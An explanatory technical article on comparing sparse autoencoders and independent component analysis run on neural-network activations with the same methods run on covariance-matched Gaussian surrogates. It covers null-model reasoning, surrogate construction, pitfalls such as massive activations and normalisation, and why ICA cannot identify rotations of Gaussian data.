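# Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis on Gaussian copies of neural network activations

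## What do sparse autoencoders and ICA look for, and why test them on Gaussian data?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and independent component analysis (ICA) are two methods for finding interpretable directions inside a neural network. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that token. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the list has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the activations for many tokens form a cloud of points. A direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the 768 entries. Researchers use both methods in the hope that some directions match things a person could name, such as legal vocabulary or apostrophes, and that the shape of the cloud is enough to find them.

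Two simple parts of that shape are where the cloud is centred and how far it spreads in each direction, which are described by its mean and covariance matrix. A Gaussian surrogate is an artificial cloud drawn at random from the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it has no further structure. If an SAE or ICA gives much the same result on the surrogate as on the real activations, that result is not evidence of anything beyond the mean and covariance.

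### A cloud and its ellipse

Suppose each activation had only two entries, so that the cloud of activations could be plotted on a page. The mean is the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between them, which is positive when the two coordinates tend to rise together. The mean and covariance matrix determine an ellipse around the centre that is longer in the directions where the cloud spreads more widely. The centre and the ellipse are the second-order structure of the data. Properties they don't determine, such as clusters, heavy tails and sparsity, are higher-order structure.

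Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes of the ellipse. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on in higher dimensions. Whitening then divides the coordinate along each axis by its standard deviation. This turns the ellipse into a circle, so every direction has variance one and directions at right angles are uncorrelated.

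Very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, give the example of a distribution that puts probability one quarter on each of the points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. A Gaussian with mean zero and variance one half in every direction has the same mean and covariance as these four points, so no calculation that uses only the mean and covariance can tell the two distributions apart.

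Real data can differ from their Gaussian counterpart just as plainly. The usual yardstick for a single direction is excess kurtosis. For the coordinate $y$ of the data along that direction,

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^2]\right)^2} - 3,$$

which is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most heavy-tailed distributions and negative for flat, compact ones. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, computed it for the simulated responses of the eye's three cone types to 503 natural images. These are not activations of a language model, but with three dimensions one can draw them. After whitening, the excess kurtosis was −0.6 along the light-dark axis, 4.3 along a roughly blue-yellow axis and 27.0 along a roughly red-green one. Contours of equal probability for the matching Gaussian are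 circles in such a plot; those of the data bulge outwards in a few lopsided directions. Belsten and colleagues had more than 225 million pixels, and they warn that tens of thousands would be too few to show the tails accurately.

### How ICA works

ICA models each data vector as a mixture $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are statistically independent sources and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix. The task is to recover both $s$ and $A$ from $x$ alone. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this with two independent sources, each uniform on an interval, so that together they fill a square. Mixing stretches the square into a parallelogram. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but one rotated by an unknown angle, which ICA must then find.

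The recipe therefore has three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean $\mu$.
2. Whiten them, for example with $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.
3. Find the rotation $W$ for which the coordinates of $Wz$ are as non-Gaussian as possible.

The central limit theorem explains the third step. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a direction that mixes several sources looks more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one. Either the absolute value of excess kurtosis or an average of the function log cosh can measure non-Gaussianity. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) use log cosh to fit ICA to the activations of three language models, with one million activations per layer. They also scale every activation to length one before centring, because a few tokens with enormous activations otherwise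 disturb the fit.

Even when the data fit its model exactly, ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. It also returns at most as many directions as the data have dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs drop that last limit. The motive is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce activations from a short list of active hidden units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

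$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ takes a weighted sum of the activation for each latent, and the function ReLU sets negative results to zero, so that a latent is either off or positive. The decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has one column per latent, the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its value. Together the columns are the dictionary. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

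$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained an early SAE for language models on a loss of this form. They kept every dictionary direction at length one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents' values smaller, without becoming any sparser.

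As a side effect, the penalty pulls all active latents towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK variant, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error alone. They used it to build an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

A few measures recur wherever people evaluate SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents that are active on one input. Explained variance is

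$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2},$$

so that always guessing the mean scores zero and perfect reconstruction scores one. Allowing more active latents raises it, and for that reason an explained variance means little without the L0 that goes with it. A dead latent is one that never fires, or almost never; Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens of silence, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% of latents dead.

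Interpretability can also be measured automatically. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses only that description to predict where the latent fires in other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match where it actually fires.

SAEs and ICA are related. A sparsity penalty favours heavy-tailed directions, along which the data are rarely large but sometimes very large, as Belsten and colleagues explain, and ICA also picks out such directions. But the two methods can describe the same data differently even when the data have real higher-order structure, as the four-point example does. An SAE with four latents does best there with decoder directions pointing up, down, left and right, since every point then needs only one active latent. ICA would choose the diagonals, because the coordinates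 along them are independent and have an excess kurtosis of −2, against −1 along the original axes.

### Why a null model is necessary

Both methods return directions whether or not the data has higher-order structure. ICA produces a set of directions from any dataset, and an SAE has as many decoder directions as its designer chose. A result on real activations therefore shows higher-order structure only if it differs from what the same method, with the same settings, returns on data without that structure.

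The four-point example is simple enough to make this comparison by hand. The SAE with four latents, only one of which can be active at a time, explains 100% of the variance of the four points. On the round Gaussian with the same covariance, the best four directions are again at right angles, any rotation of them does equally well, and the SAE explains $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi$ of the variance, about 82%. The method therefore reaches 82% without any higher-order structure to exploit, and only the remaining 18 percentage points come from such structure in the data. With eight evenly spaced latents, the Gaussian figure rises to 95%. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct anything perfectly by covering the whole space with directions, but its dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

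In real networks the free part of the score can be larger still. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where about 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and still missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction. A Gaussian surrogate of this layer would have the same dominant direction with the same share. Two latents pointing opposite ways along it, never active together, would reconstruct it exactly, so an explained variance of 99.9% is within reach on the surrogate at an L0 of one. (This is a derivation from the covariance; Delisle and Tan did not train on a surrogate.)

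Researchers in other fields have learned to distrust results that haven't been compared with a null model, a version of the data or system deliberately made to have little structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the day. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar artefacts and that researchers should test their findings against explicit null models, the most obvious being the same network with random weights.

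In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran that test on SAEs. Across the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, SAEs trained on randomised networks often had interpretability scores and reconstruction measures close to those for the trained networks. This weakens the scores as evidence of learned computation. The SAEs may still have found real structure, because a randomised network still receives real text. In text, some tokens are common and most are rare, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may largely preserve this sparse structure or even add to it. A Gaussian surrogate removes that possibility by discarding all higher-order structure, whether it came from training, the architecture or the text.

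PCA cannot distinguish real activations from the surrogate, because its directions and their variances depend only on the covariance matrix, which is the same for both by construction. The PCA results should therefore match, apart from sampling error, which makes PCA a good check that the surrogate was built correctly. Showing that an SAE beats PCA on real activations is not enough either. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents were much more interpretable than PCA, ICA and random directions in the early layers, but this comparison doesn't show how the SAE latents would have scored on data without the structure in question.

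### The state of the evidence

No published experiment appears to have trained both SAEs and ICA on fully covariance-matched surrogates of language-model activations and reported the measures above, but earlier papers have used such surrogates for another purpose. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses similar points. Both papers pushed GPT-2's activations towards the random points to see how the output changed, and neither trained a dictionary on them.

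The closest measurements come from controls that share some features of a surrogate. Heap and colleagues kept a trained Pythia model but replaced its token embeddings, the vectors that represent text at the network's input, with fresh Gaussian noise at every token. Interpretability scores fell to nearly chance, and explained variance was often far lower than for the other versions of the model. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) reports on SAEs trained on a vision model's activations to 1.3 million images of pure Gaussian noise. In both experiments, the noise passes through the network's nonlinear layers before it reaches the SAE, so the resulting activations need not be Gaussian or have the same covariance as real activations.

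Two other controls use real activations but random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept an SAE's decoder directions at or near random starting values, some of them drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations. One type of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.79 when its directions could move only slightly, compared with 0.85 after full training. Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of their ICA directions with that of random directions in the same activations. The comparison shows that ICA finds unusual directions, but it doesn't show how unusual the best directions would be if an equally thorough search were run on Gaussian data of the same size.

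Theory answers much of the question for ICA. Whitened Gaussian data has the same distribution after any rotation, so it contains no information about which rotation to choose. Hyvärinen and Oja's argument for this applies to any Gaussian surrogate, whichever network it imitates. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the effects of finite samples. For SAEs, we can predict from theory whether some of the measures should rise or fall, but their size on a surrogate of a real layer has so far only been inferred from the controls.

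## How is a Gaussian copy of activations made, and what does it keep?

Making a Gaussian surrogate takes a few lines of code. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, gives a recipe that works for any cloud of $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each:

1. Compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the real data.
2. Add a small constant, called a ridge, to the diagonal: $\Sigma = \hat\Sigma + 10^{-6}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the total variance, so the ridge is one millionth of the average variance per direction.
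3. Compute the Cholesky factor $L$, the lower-triangular matrix for which $LL^\top = \Sigma$.
4. For each new sample, draw a vector $\varepsilon$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and set $x = \hat\mu + L\varepsilon$.

The last step gives the right covariance because the entries of $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated with variance one, so the covariance of $L\varepsilon$ is $L I L^\top = \Sigma$. Suppose two coordinates have variances 4 and 2 and covariance 2. Then $L$ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and a sample is $(2\varepsilon_1,\ \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$ plus the mean. The two coordinates tend to rise together because both include $\varepsilon_1$.

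The ridge keeps the Cholesky step from failing when some direction has no variance. For example, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, drew Gaussian points of this kind for GPT-2 Small, using activations shifted so that the 768 entries of each one average zero. The direction in which all entries are equal then has exactly zero variance. Replacing the Cholesky factor with the principal axes, each scaled by its standard deviation, avoids the problem without a ridge.

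### What survives and what is lost

The Gaussian copy keeps everything that the mean and covariance determine, apart from the effects of the ridge and sampling error. This includes the principal axes and their variances, the expected squared length, $\lVert\hat\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$, and the best linear prediction of one coordinate from the others.

The Gaussian copy loses any clusters, heavy tails and sparsity in the real activations. Its samples don't correspond to tokens in a text, so there is no passage to look up when one activates an SAE latent. Successive samples are also independent, unlike the activations of neighbouring words.

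The reason for choosing a Gaussian is that it has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same mean and covariance: it adds the least structure beyond the moments it matches. The proof is short. Let $g$ be the Gaussian and $p$ any other density with the same mean and covariance. The logarithm of $g$ is a quadratic function, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance and is the same under $p$ as under $g$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $g$, which is never negative, then reduces to

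$$D(p\,\Vert\,g) = h(g) - h(p) \ge 0,$$

where $h$ is differential entropy. The gap is zero only if $p$ is the Gaussian itself, and it measures how much higher-order structure the surrogate discards. For the uniform square that illustrated ICA earlier, the gap is about 0.18 nats per coordinate.

A Gaussian copy discards some structure that matters to the network. Heimersheim and Mendel pushed GPT-2's activations in random directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they started from a real activation, the predictions barely changed until the push had turned the activation by about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from a Gaussian point. For other measurements, matching the covariance is nearly enough to reproduce the result from real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that pushes along the difference between two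 Gaussian points had almost the same average effect on the output as pushes along the difference between two real activations.

### Origins in the search for chaos

The method comes from physics. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers looked for chaos in measured time series by estimating a dimension: a low value suggested that a few hidden variables drove the system. But a series in which each value merely resembles the last can also produce a low estimate. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, proposed to settle such cases by simulation. One states a null hypothesis, generates many artificial series that satisfy it, computes the same statistic $Q$ on all of them, and reports

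$$S = \frac{\lvert Q_{\text{data}} - \bar Q_{\text{surrogates}}\rvert}{s_{\text{surrogates}}},$$

the distance from the surrogates' mean in units of their standard deviation.

Their null hypotheses increase in complexity. The simplest surrogate is independent Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the data. Shuffling the time order keeps the exact set of values but destroys every relation between them. A third surrogate is made by taking the Fourier transform of the series, randomising the phases and transforming back, which keeps the power spectrum and therefore all linear correlation over time. This one is the most similar to the Gaussian surrogate for activations, but it keeps correlations between points in time instead of between coordinates.

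In one test, Theiler and colleagues used the Mackey–Glass equation, a system known to be chaotic with a dimension of about 3. When they sampled it far too often and analysed it badly, the estimated dimension settled at a low value, which would suggest chaos. But the surrogates' estimates also settled at a low value, and the difference never exceeded three standard deviations. The low estimate was therefore not evidence of chaos, even though the system is chaotic. With sparser sampling and a better analysis, the system clearly differed from its surrogates. Surrogates also revealed a fault in a standard estimator of the Lyapunov exponent. The exponent should be positive only when nearby trajectories diverge, but the estimate was often positive for linear surrogates whose trajectories converge.

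In 2022, a reader of one of the first reports on using SAEs for language models made a similar request. The reader asked for tests on data that clearly have few features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussians or random points in a square, to see whether the method gave strong false positives. One of the researchers replied that they would also be curious to see the results.

### A precedent from word embeddings

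Quigley's study shows what such a test looks like on language data. It concerns GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that assign each word a single vector of 300 numbers, whatever the context. Quigley trained neither an SAE nor ICA on them, but asked whether popular measures of their geometry detect anything beyond the covariance. The main analysis took 2,000 words from each embedding, spread evenly over frequency bands, and scaled every vector to length one. For each null, Quigley drew ten surrogates of the same size and computed the standardised excess

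$$\sigma_T = \frac{T(X) - \bar T(Z)}{s(Z)},$$

where $T(X)$ is the statistic on the real vectors and $\bar T(Z)$ and $s(Z)$ are its mean and standard deviation over the surrogates. This is Theiler's measure with the sign kept. An absolute value of 3 or more counted as a departure.

Intrinsic dimension easily distinguished the word vectors from their Gaussian surrogates. The Levina–Bickel estimator infers dimension from how quickly the distances to a point's nearest neighbours grow, here the nearest 20. It gave 25.9 for GloVe and 27.2 for Word2Vec, while their surrogates averaged 60.6 and 71.3, a difference of more than 100 standard deviations in both cases. The surrogates fill all 300 dimensions, so the estimator gives values that are far too low at this sample size. The gap between the word vectors and their surrogates is real, but it would be wrong to say that word vectors have 26 dimensions.

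The word embeddings were not clearly more hyperbolic than their Gaussian surrogates. Gromov's $\delta$ measures how far the distances among points are from those in a tree, and Khrulkov and colleagues had taken a low ratio of $\delta$ to the diameter of the point cloud as evidence that data suit tree-like, hyperbolic geometry. The ratio was 0.095 for GloVe and 0.086 for Word2Vec, while their surrogates averaged 0.107 and 0.100, differences of 1.3 and 2.0 standard deviations.

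A difference from the Gaussian copy doesn't show where the structure comes from. Quigley therefore trained new embeddings on Wikipedia text and on shuffled copies of it, in which each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts. For skip-gram, the algorithm behind Word2Vec, shuffling removed 87% of the gap in dimension, so most of that gap depends on which words occur together. The overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words was far higher than in the Gaussian copy, but shuffled text reproduced 91% of that excess. In the shuffled version, the overlap came from a few hub words that were near everything.

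The scores look more precise than they are, because $s(Z)$ reflects only the variation among surrogates, and ten draws are few for estimating a standard deviation. When Quigley drew a second sample of words from the same embedding, some statistics moved by about three null standard deviations, so Quigley treats results within about seven null standard deviations as provisional.

### Matching the covariance in practice

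As a check on the surrogates, Quigley compared their participation ratio with that of the data:

$$P = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes. $P$ is 300 if all 300 directions have equal variance and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. It depends only on the covariance, so a well-made surrogate should reproduce it. The GloVe surrogates did, to within 1.8 standard deviations. The Word2Vec surrogates missed by 13, with variance more concentrated than in the data. Quigley argues that this error makes the reported gaps in dimension smaller rather than larger, so it does not undermine them.

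Much of this kind of mismatch follows from sampling alone. The fitted covariance already contains the random error of the first sample, and drawing $n$ new points adds a second helping. For a Gaussian sample of size $n$, a standard calculation gives approximately

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{surrogate}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

For the skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, before scaling to length one, $P$ is 127 and $n$ is 2,000, so the surrogates should fall short by 7.6. Quigley's tables show a shortfall of 7.7. With a million activations, the shortfall would be negligible, since $P$ can't exceed the number of dimensions.

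Theiler and Prichard, in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, show how to eliminate the second error. They distinguish typical realisations, which are ordinary draws from the fitted model, from constrained realisations, which they adjust so that the sample moments exactly equal those of the data. In one dimension, this means shifting and rescaling each draw. In many dimensions, it means whitening the draw with its own sample covariance and then applying the covariance of the data, a step Quigley suggests for future work.

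The adjustment matters when the statistic depends on the mean or covariance. Theiler and Prichard tested whether data were Gaussian using the plain average of $x^4$, which grows with the variance. With typical realisations, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time almost never did so, and it also missed non-Gaussian data. Constrained realisations fixed both problems. An SAE's explained variance also depends on the covariance, but excess kurtosis after whitening does not, because whitened Gaussian samples of the same size and dimension have the same distribution whatever their original mean and covariance.

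Estimating the covariance from too few samples causes worse errors. A covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate entries, and if there are no more samples than dimensions, the fitted Gaussian is confined to a lower-dimensional slice of the space. When there are more samples than dimensions, random matrix theory gives the size of the error. If the true variance is one in every direction and the samples are independent, 2,000 samples in 300 dimensions would give estimated variances along the principal axes from about 0.38 to 1.92. In 768 dimensions, the range would be 0.71 to 1.33 with 32,000 samples, the number used for the Gaussian points in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, and 0.95 to 1.06 with a million. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so real activations need more samples to reach the same accuracy.

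When data are scarce, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage replaces the estimate with a weighted average of $\hat\Sigma$ and a covariance that has the same total variance spread equally in every direction. This makes the matrix usable but spreads the surrogate's variance too evenly. Quigley tested it on 50 to 200 Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, each scaled to length one. When the true covariance was elongated, the dimension estimates fell 2.9 to 4.6 standard deviations below the null built from the shrunken covariance, even though the data had no hidden structure. For language models, collecting more tokens is usually better.

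### A few enormous activations

More tokens don't help if a few of them determine the covariance. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector are huge at certain tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with maxima of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B.

 That is a gap of more than two orders of magnitude between models of similar design.

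*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these values to the first position of the text, whatever token is there, and to delimiters such as full stops and newlines.

A Gaussian fit turns these rare spikes into variation at every token. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 along some direction and all others have the value zero, which gives a standard deviation of about 100. The surrogate has the same variance, but a typical sample lies about 100 away from the mean, rather than at zero like an ordinary token, and practically none reaches 1,000. On such a layer, a comparison between real and surrogate activations mostly measures how a method handles the spikes.

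Leaving out the first position solves the problem in some models. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the share of variance along the first principal component from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For a model like Qwen, one can remove the first principal component, as they did when training their corrected SAEs, and fit the Gaussian to what remains. Either way, the real activations in the comparison need the same treatment as the activations used to fit the Gaussian.

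### Length and normalisation

When many directions share the variance, Gaussian samples nearly all lie at about the same distance from the mean. The squared distance has expectation $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and variance $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, so the relative spread of the distance is roughly $1/\sqrt{2P}$. For a Gaussian with equal variance in all 768 dimensions, this is 2.6%. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, $P$ is close to 1 and the distances vary widely.

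Real vectors often vary more in length than Gaussian ones. Quigley measured a relative spread in length of 12% for GloVe and 30% for Word2Vec, while a centred Gaussian with GloVe's participation ratio of 134 would have about 6%. This variation is higher-order structure. Scaling each vector from an isotropic Gaussian by a random factor with a spread of 30% gives every direction an excess kurtosis of about 1, even though no direction is special. ICA or an SAE could therefore give different results on real activations and their Gaussian copies merely because the real ones vary more in length.

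Scaling every vector to length one removes the difference in length, but leaves a choice of whether to fit the Gaussian before or after scaling. Quigley scaled the real vectors, fitted the Gaussian to them, and then scaled the samples too. The final scaling alters the covariance slightly, and the resulting distribution no longer has maximum entropy among distributions on the sphere. Fitting the Gaussian to the raw vectors and scaling the samples afterwards matches the covariance of the raw vectors, but not that of the scaled vectors the method receives. Fitting it to the scaled vectors and leaving the samples unscaled matches the covariance the method receives, but the samples then vary in length. None of these procedures preserves both the covariance and the fixed length exactly, so a study should state which it used and check the covariance of the data given to the SAE or ICA.

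Scaling the vectors can change the result. For GloVe vectors at their original length, the hyperbolicity ratio was 0.047, compared with 0.097 for the surrogates, a difference of 5.3 standard deviations. The scaled vectors had shown no such difference. The gap in intrinsic dimension appeared with and without scaling.

### Other surrogates

Several simpler or stricter surrogates keep a different part of the data.

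| Surrogate | How to make it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution | Number of samples and dimensions |
| Variance-matched Gaussian | Draw each coordinate independently, with its own mean and variance | Mean and variance of each coordinate |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | $\hat\mu + L\varepsilon$ | Mean and full covariance |
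| Coordinate-wise permutation | Shuffle each coordinate separately across the samples | Exact distribution of each coordinate |
| Norm-matched Gaussian | Draw Gaussian directions and rescale them to the lengths of real activations | Distribution of lengths, and roughly the covariance |

The isotropic Gaussian is a weak baseline because data can differ from it through their covariance alone. Every statistic in Quigley's GloVe analysis differed from its value under an isotropic Gaussian, including those that the covariance explained. This baseline can also make an effect of covariance look like a defect in SAEs. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed GPT-2 far more than an isotropic error of the same size did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* repeated the comparison with covariance-matched errors, and most of the difference disappeared,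 though the reduction varied by layer.

A Gaussian copy that matches only the variance of each coordinate depends on which coordinates are used. Matching variances in the network's own coordinates discards all correlations between them. Matching variances along the principal axes gives the same Gaussian as matching the full covariance, because the activations are uncorrelated along those axes.

Permutation keeps heavy tails in individual coordinates, such as those that carry enormous activations. In the earlier example of four points at (0, ±1) and (±1, 0), it produces nine points, the original four plus the centre and the four corners, because the two coordinates no longer depend on each other. Permuted data is a poor null for ICA because its coordinates are independent by construction and may be far from Gaussian, which is the kind of data ICA can separate.

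The norm-matched Gaussian tests whether variation in length alone explains a result. Rescaling samples directly to the raw lengths generally changes the covariance. To avoid this, one can scale each random direction in whitened coordinates to the whitened length of a real activation, then undo the whitening with $L$. The squared whitened lengths average $d$, so the expected covariance matches that of the activations. The samples then have heavy tails from the variation in length, equally strong in every whitened direction, and no clusters or preferred axes.

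## What does ICA return when the data are Gaussian?

With unlimited Gaussian data, ICA cannot distinguish one rotation from another. With a finite sample it still returns a full set of components, and some of them can look clearly non-Gaussian, because the algorithm searches for directions in which the sample deviates from a Gaussian by chance. The size of this effect depends on the number of samples, the number of dimensions and the algorithm.

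### Every rotation fits equally well

After whitening, a Gaussian surrogate in $d$ dimensions has the density

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}.$$

This depends only on the length of $z$. A rotation $Q$ leaves lengths unchanged, so $Qz$ has the same density as $z$. The coordinate of $z$ along any unit vector $w$ is therefore a standard normal variable $\nu$, and for any function $G$ that ICA might use to measure non-Gaussianity,

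$$\mathbb{E}\,G(w\cdot z) = \mathbb{E}\,G(\nu) \quad\text{for every } w.$$

When the data are Gaussian, the ICA objective has the same value for every rotation of the whitened data, so the rotation cannot be identified. This holds for kurtosis, log cosh and any other contrast function.

The ICA model fits Gaussian data perfectly. Uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent, so the whitened principal components are valid independent sources, and so is every rotation of them. In their 2001 textbook, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja describe whitening as half of the ICA problem, since it leaves a rotation with $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters. For $d = 768$, Gaussian data contain no information about these 294,528 parameters.

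### Two sources and their Gaussian copy

Two sources are enough to show the difference. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent with variance one and the Laplace density $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}e^{-\sqrt2|s|}$, which has a sharp peak at zero, heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of 3. Look at the data along a direction at angle $t$ to the first axis, so that $y = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$. For independent variables the fourth-order cumulants add, and multiplying a variable by $c$ multiplies its cumulant by $c^4$. Since $y$ also has variance one, its excess kurtosis is

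$$\kappa(t) = 3\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

This is 3 along each axis and falls to 1.5 at 45 degrees. ICA can reach a peak from almost any starting point. FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, took only two steps in the textbook's example with two heavy-tailed sources.

The Gaussian copy of these data has the same mean and covariance, and $\kappa(t) = 0$ at every angle.

If only $s_1$ is Laplace and $s_2$ is Gaussian, the curve is $3\cos^4 t$. ICA can still find the first source, and the second must be at right angles to it. If there were two Gaussian sources, ICA could not separate them, because the data have the same distribution along every direction in the plane they span.

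### At most one Gaussian source

Comon (1994) proved in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that the data determine the mixing matrix, up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, if the data are an invertible mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian.

The proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

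Suppose two sets of independent, unit-variance sources, $s$ and $s'$, explain the same data. Then $s' = Cs$ for some matrix $C$, which must be orthogonal because both sets have identity covariance. If a source $s_j$ contributed to two coordinates of $s'$, it would have a nonzero weight in two independent sums, so it would be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore contributes to just one coordinate of $s'$. Since $C$ is orthogonal, the source's weight there is ±1 and no other source contributes to that coordinate. If only one source is Gaussian, it must match the one remaining coordinate up to sign, so $s'$ equals $s$ up to order and signs.

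*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof based on the second derivatives of the logarithm of the density. Coordinates are independent exactly when all the mixed second derivatives are zero everywhere. For a whitened Gaussian, the matrix of second derivatives is minus the identity at every point under every rotation. For other distributions, the matrix generally changes from point to point, and this variation can determine a set of axes.

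The sources of a Gaussian surrogate remain unidentifiable even if we assume more sources than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis does. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that Comon's condition covers only the case with no more sources than observed coordinates, and they work out when larger sets are identifiable. But by a theorem of Cramér, a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every term is, so all the sources of a Gaussian surrogate would have to be Gaussian. The data would then determine only $AA^\top$, which stays the same when the sources are rotated.

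Real activations may well contain both non-Gaussian sources and a Gaussian remainder. ICA can then recover the non-Gaussian sources, but the rest of its 768 components form an arbitrary basis for the remainder. The output does not indicate which components belong to which group.

### Why a finite sample still yields components

In practice, ICA maximises an average over $n$ samples, and this average varies between directions even when the data are Gaussian. For a direction fixed in advance, the sample excess kurtosis of Gaussian data has a standard error of $\sqrt{24/n}$, or about 0.005 for a million samples. ICA uses the data to select directions, so it can find ones with sample excess kurtosis far above 0.005.

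The simplest way is to aim at one sample. Take $w = z_1/\lVert z_1\rVert$. The projection of $z_1$ onto $w$ is its full length, about $\sqrt d$, so this one sample adds $d^2/n$ to the average fourth power. Whitening fixes the mean square along $w$ at one, which leaves the other samples with a mean square of about $1 - d/n$. They are still close to Gaussian, so

$$\hat\kappa(w) \approx \frac{d^2}{n} + 3\left(1-\frac dn\right)^2 - 3 \approx \frac{d^2}{n}.$$

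The neglected terms come to less than 1% for $d = 768$. Samples vary in length, and a search can pick the longest. The table gives the resulting excess kurtosis for a million Gaussian samples at the widths of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

| Direction | $d = 768$ | $d = 2{,}304$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance (standard error) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Aimed at a typical sample | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| Aimed at the longest sample | about 0.9 | about 7 |

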